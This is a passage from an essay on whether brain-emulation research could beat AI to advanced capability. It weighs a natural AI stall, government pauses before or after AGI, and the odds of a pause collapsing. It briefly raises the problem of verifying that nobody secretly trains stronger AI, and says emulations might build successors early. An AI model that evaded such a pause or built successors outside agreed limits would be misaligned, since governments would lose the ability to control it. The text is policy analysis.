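AI progress might stall on its own, perhaps because making models larger stopped improving them and nobody found a better method. Emulation researchers would then have more time, but they would probably still have decades of work left. Much more money would help, though a field of 500 people could not use it all at once. New researchers would need years of training, and neurons would still take months to mature.

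Governments could also pause AI development. If Schons's dates are right, a pause that began today might have to last more than 20 years for emulation to come first. A pause after AGI but before superintelligence could be much shorter. One or two years might be enough if governments let people use the AGI for emulation research.

The difference matters because long pauses are harder to maintain. A pause with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each month would have an 89 percent chance of lasting a year, but only a 9 percent chance of lasting twenty years. The pause would also have to let emulation researchers use large numbers of AI chips, which would make it harder for governments to check that nobody was secretly training a more powerful AI.

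Even if emulations came first, they might not stay ahead for long, because they could do AI research themselves. Unless the pause also applied to them, they might build their own successors early on.
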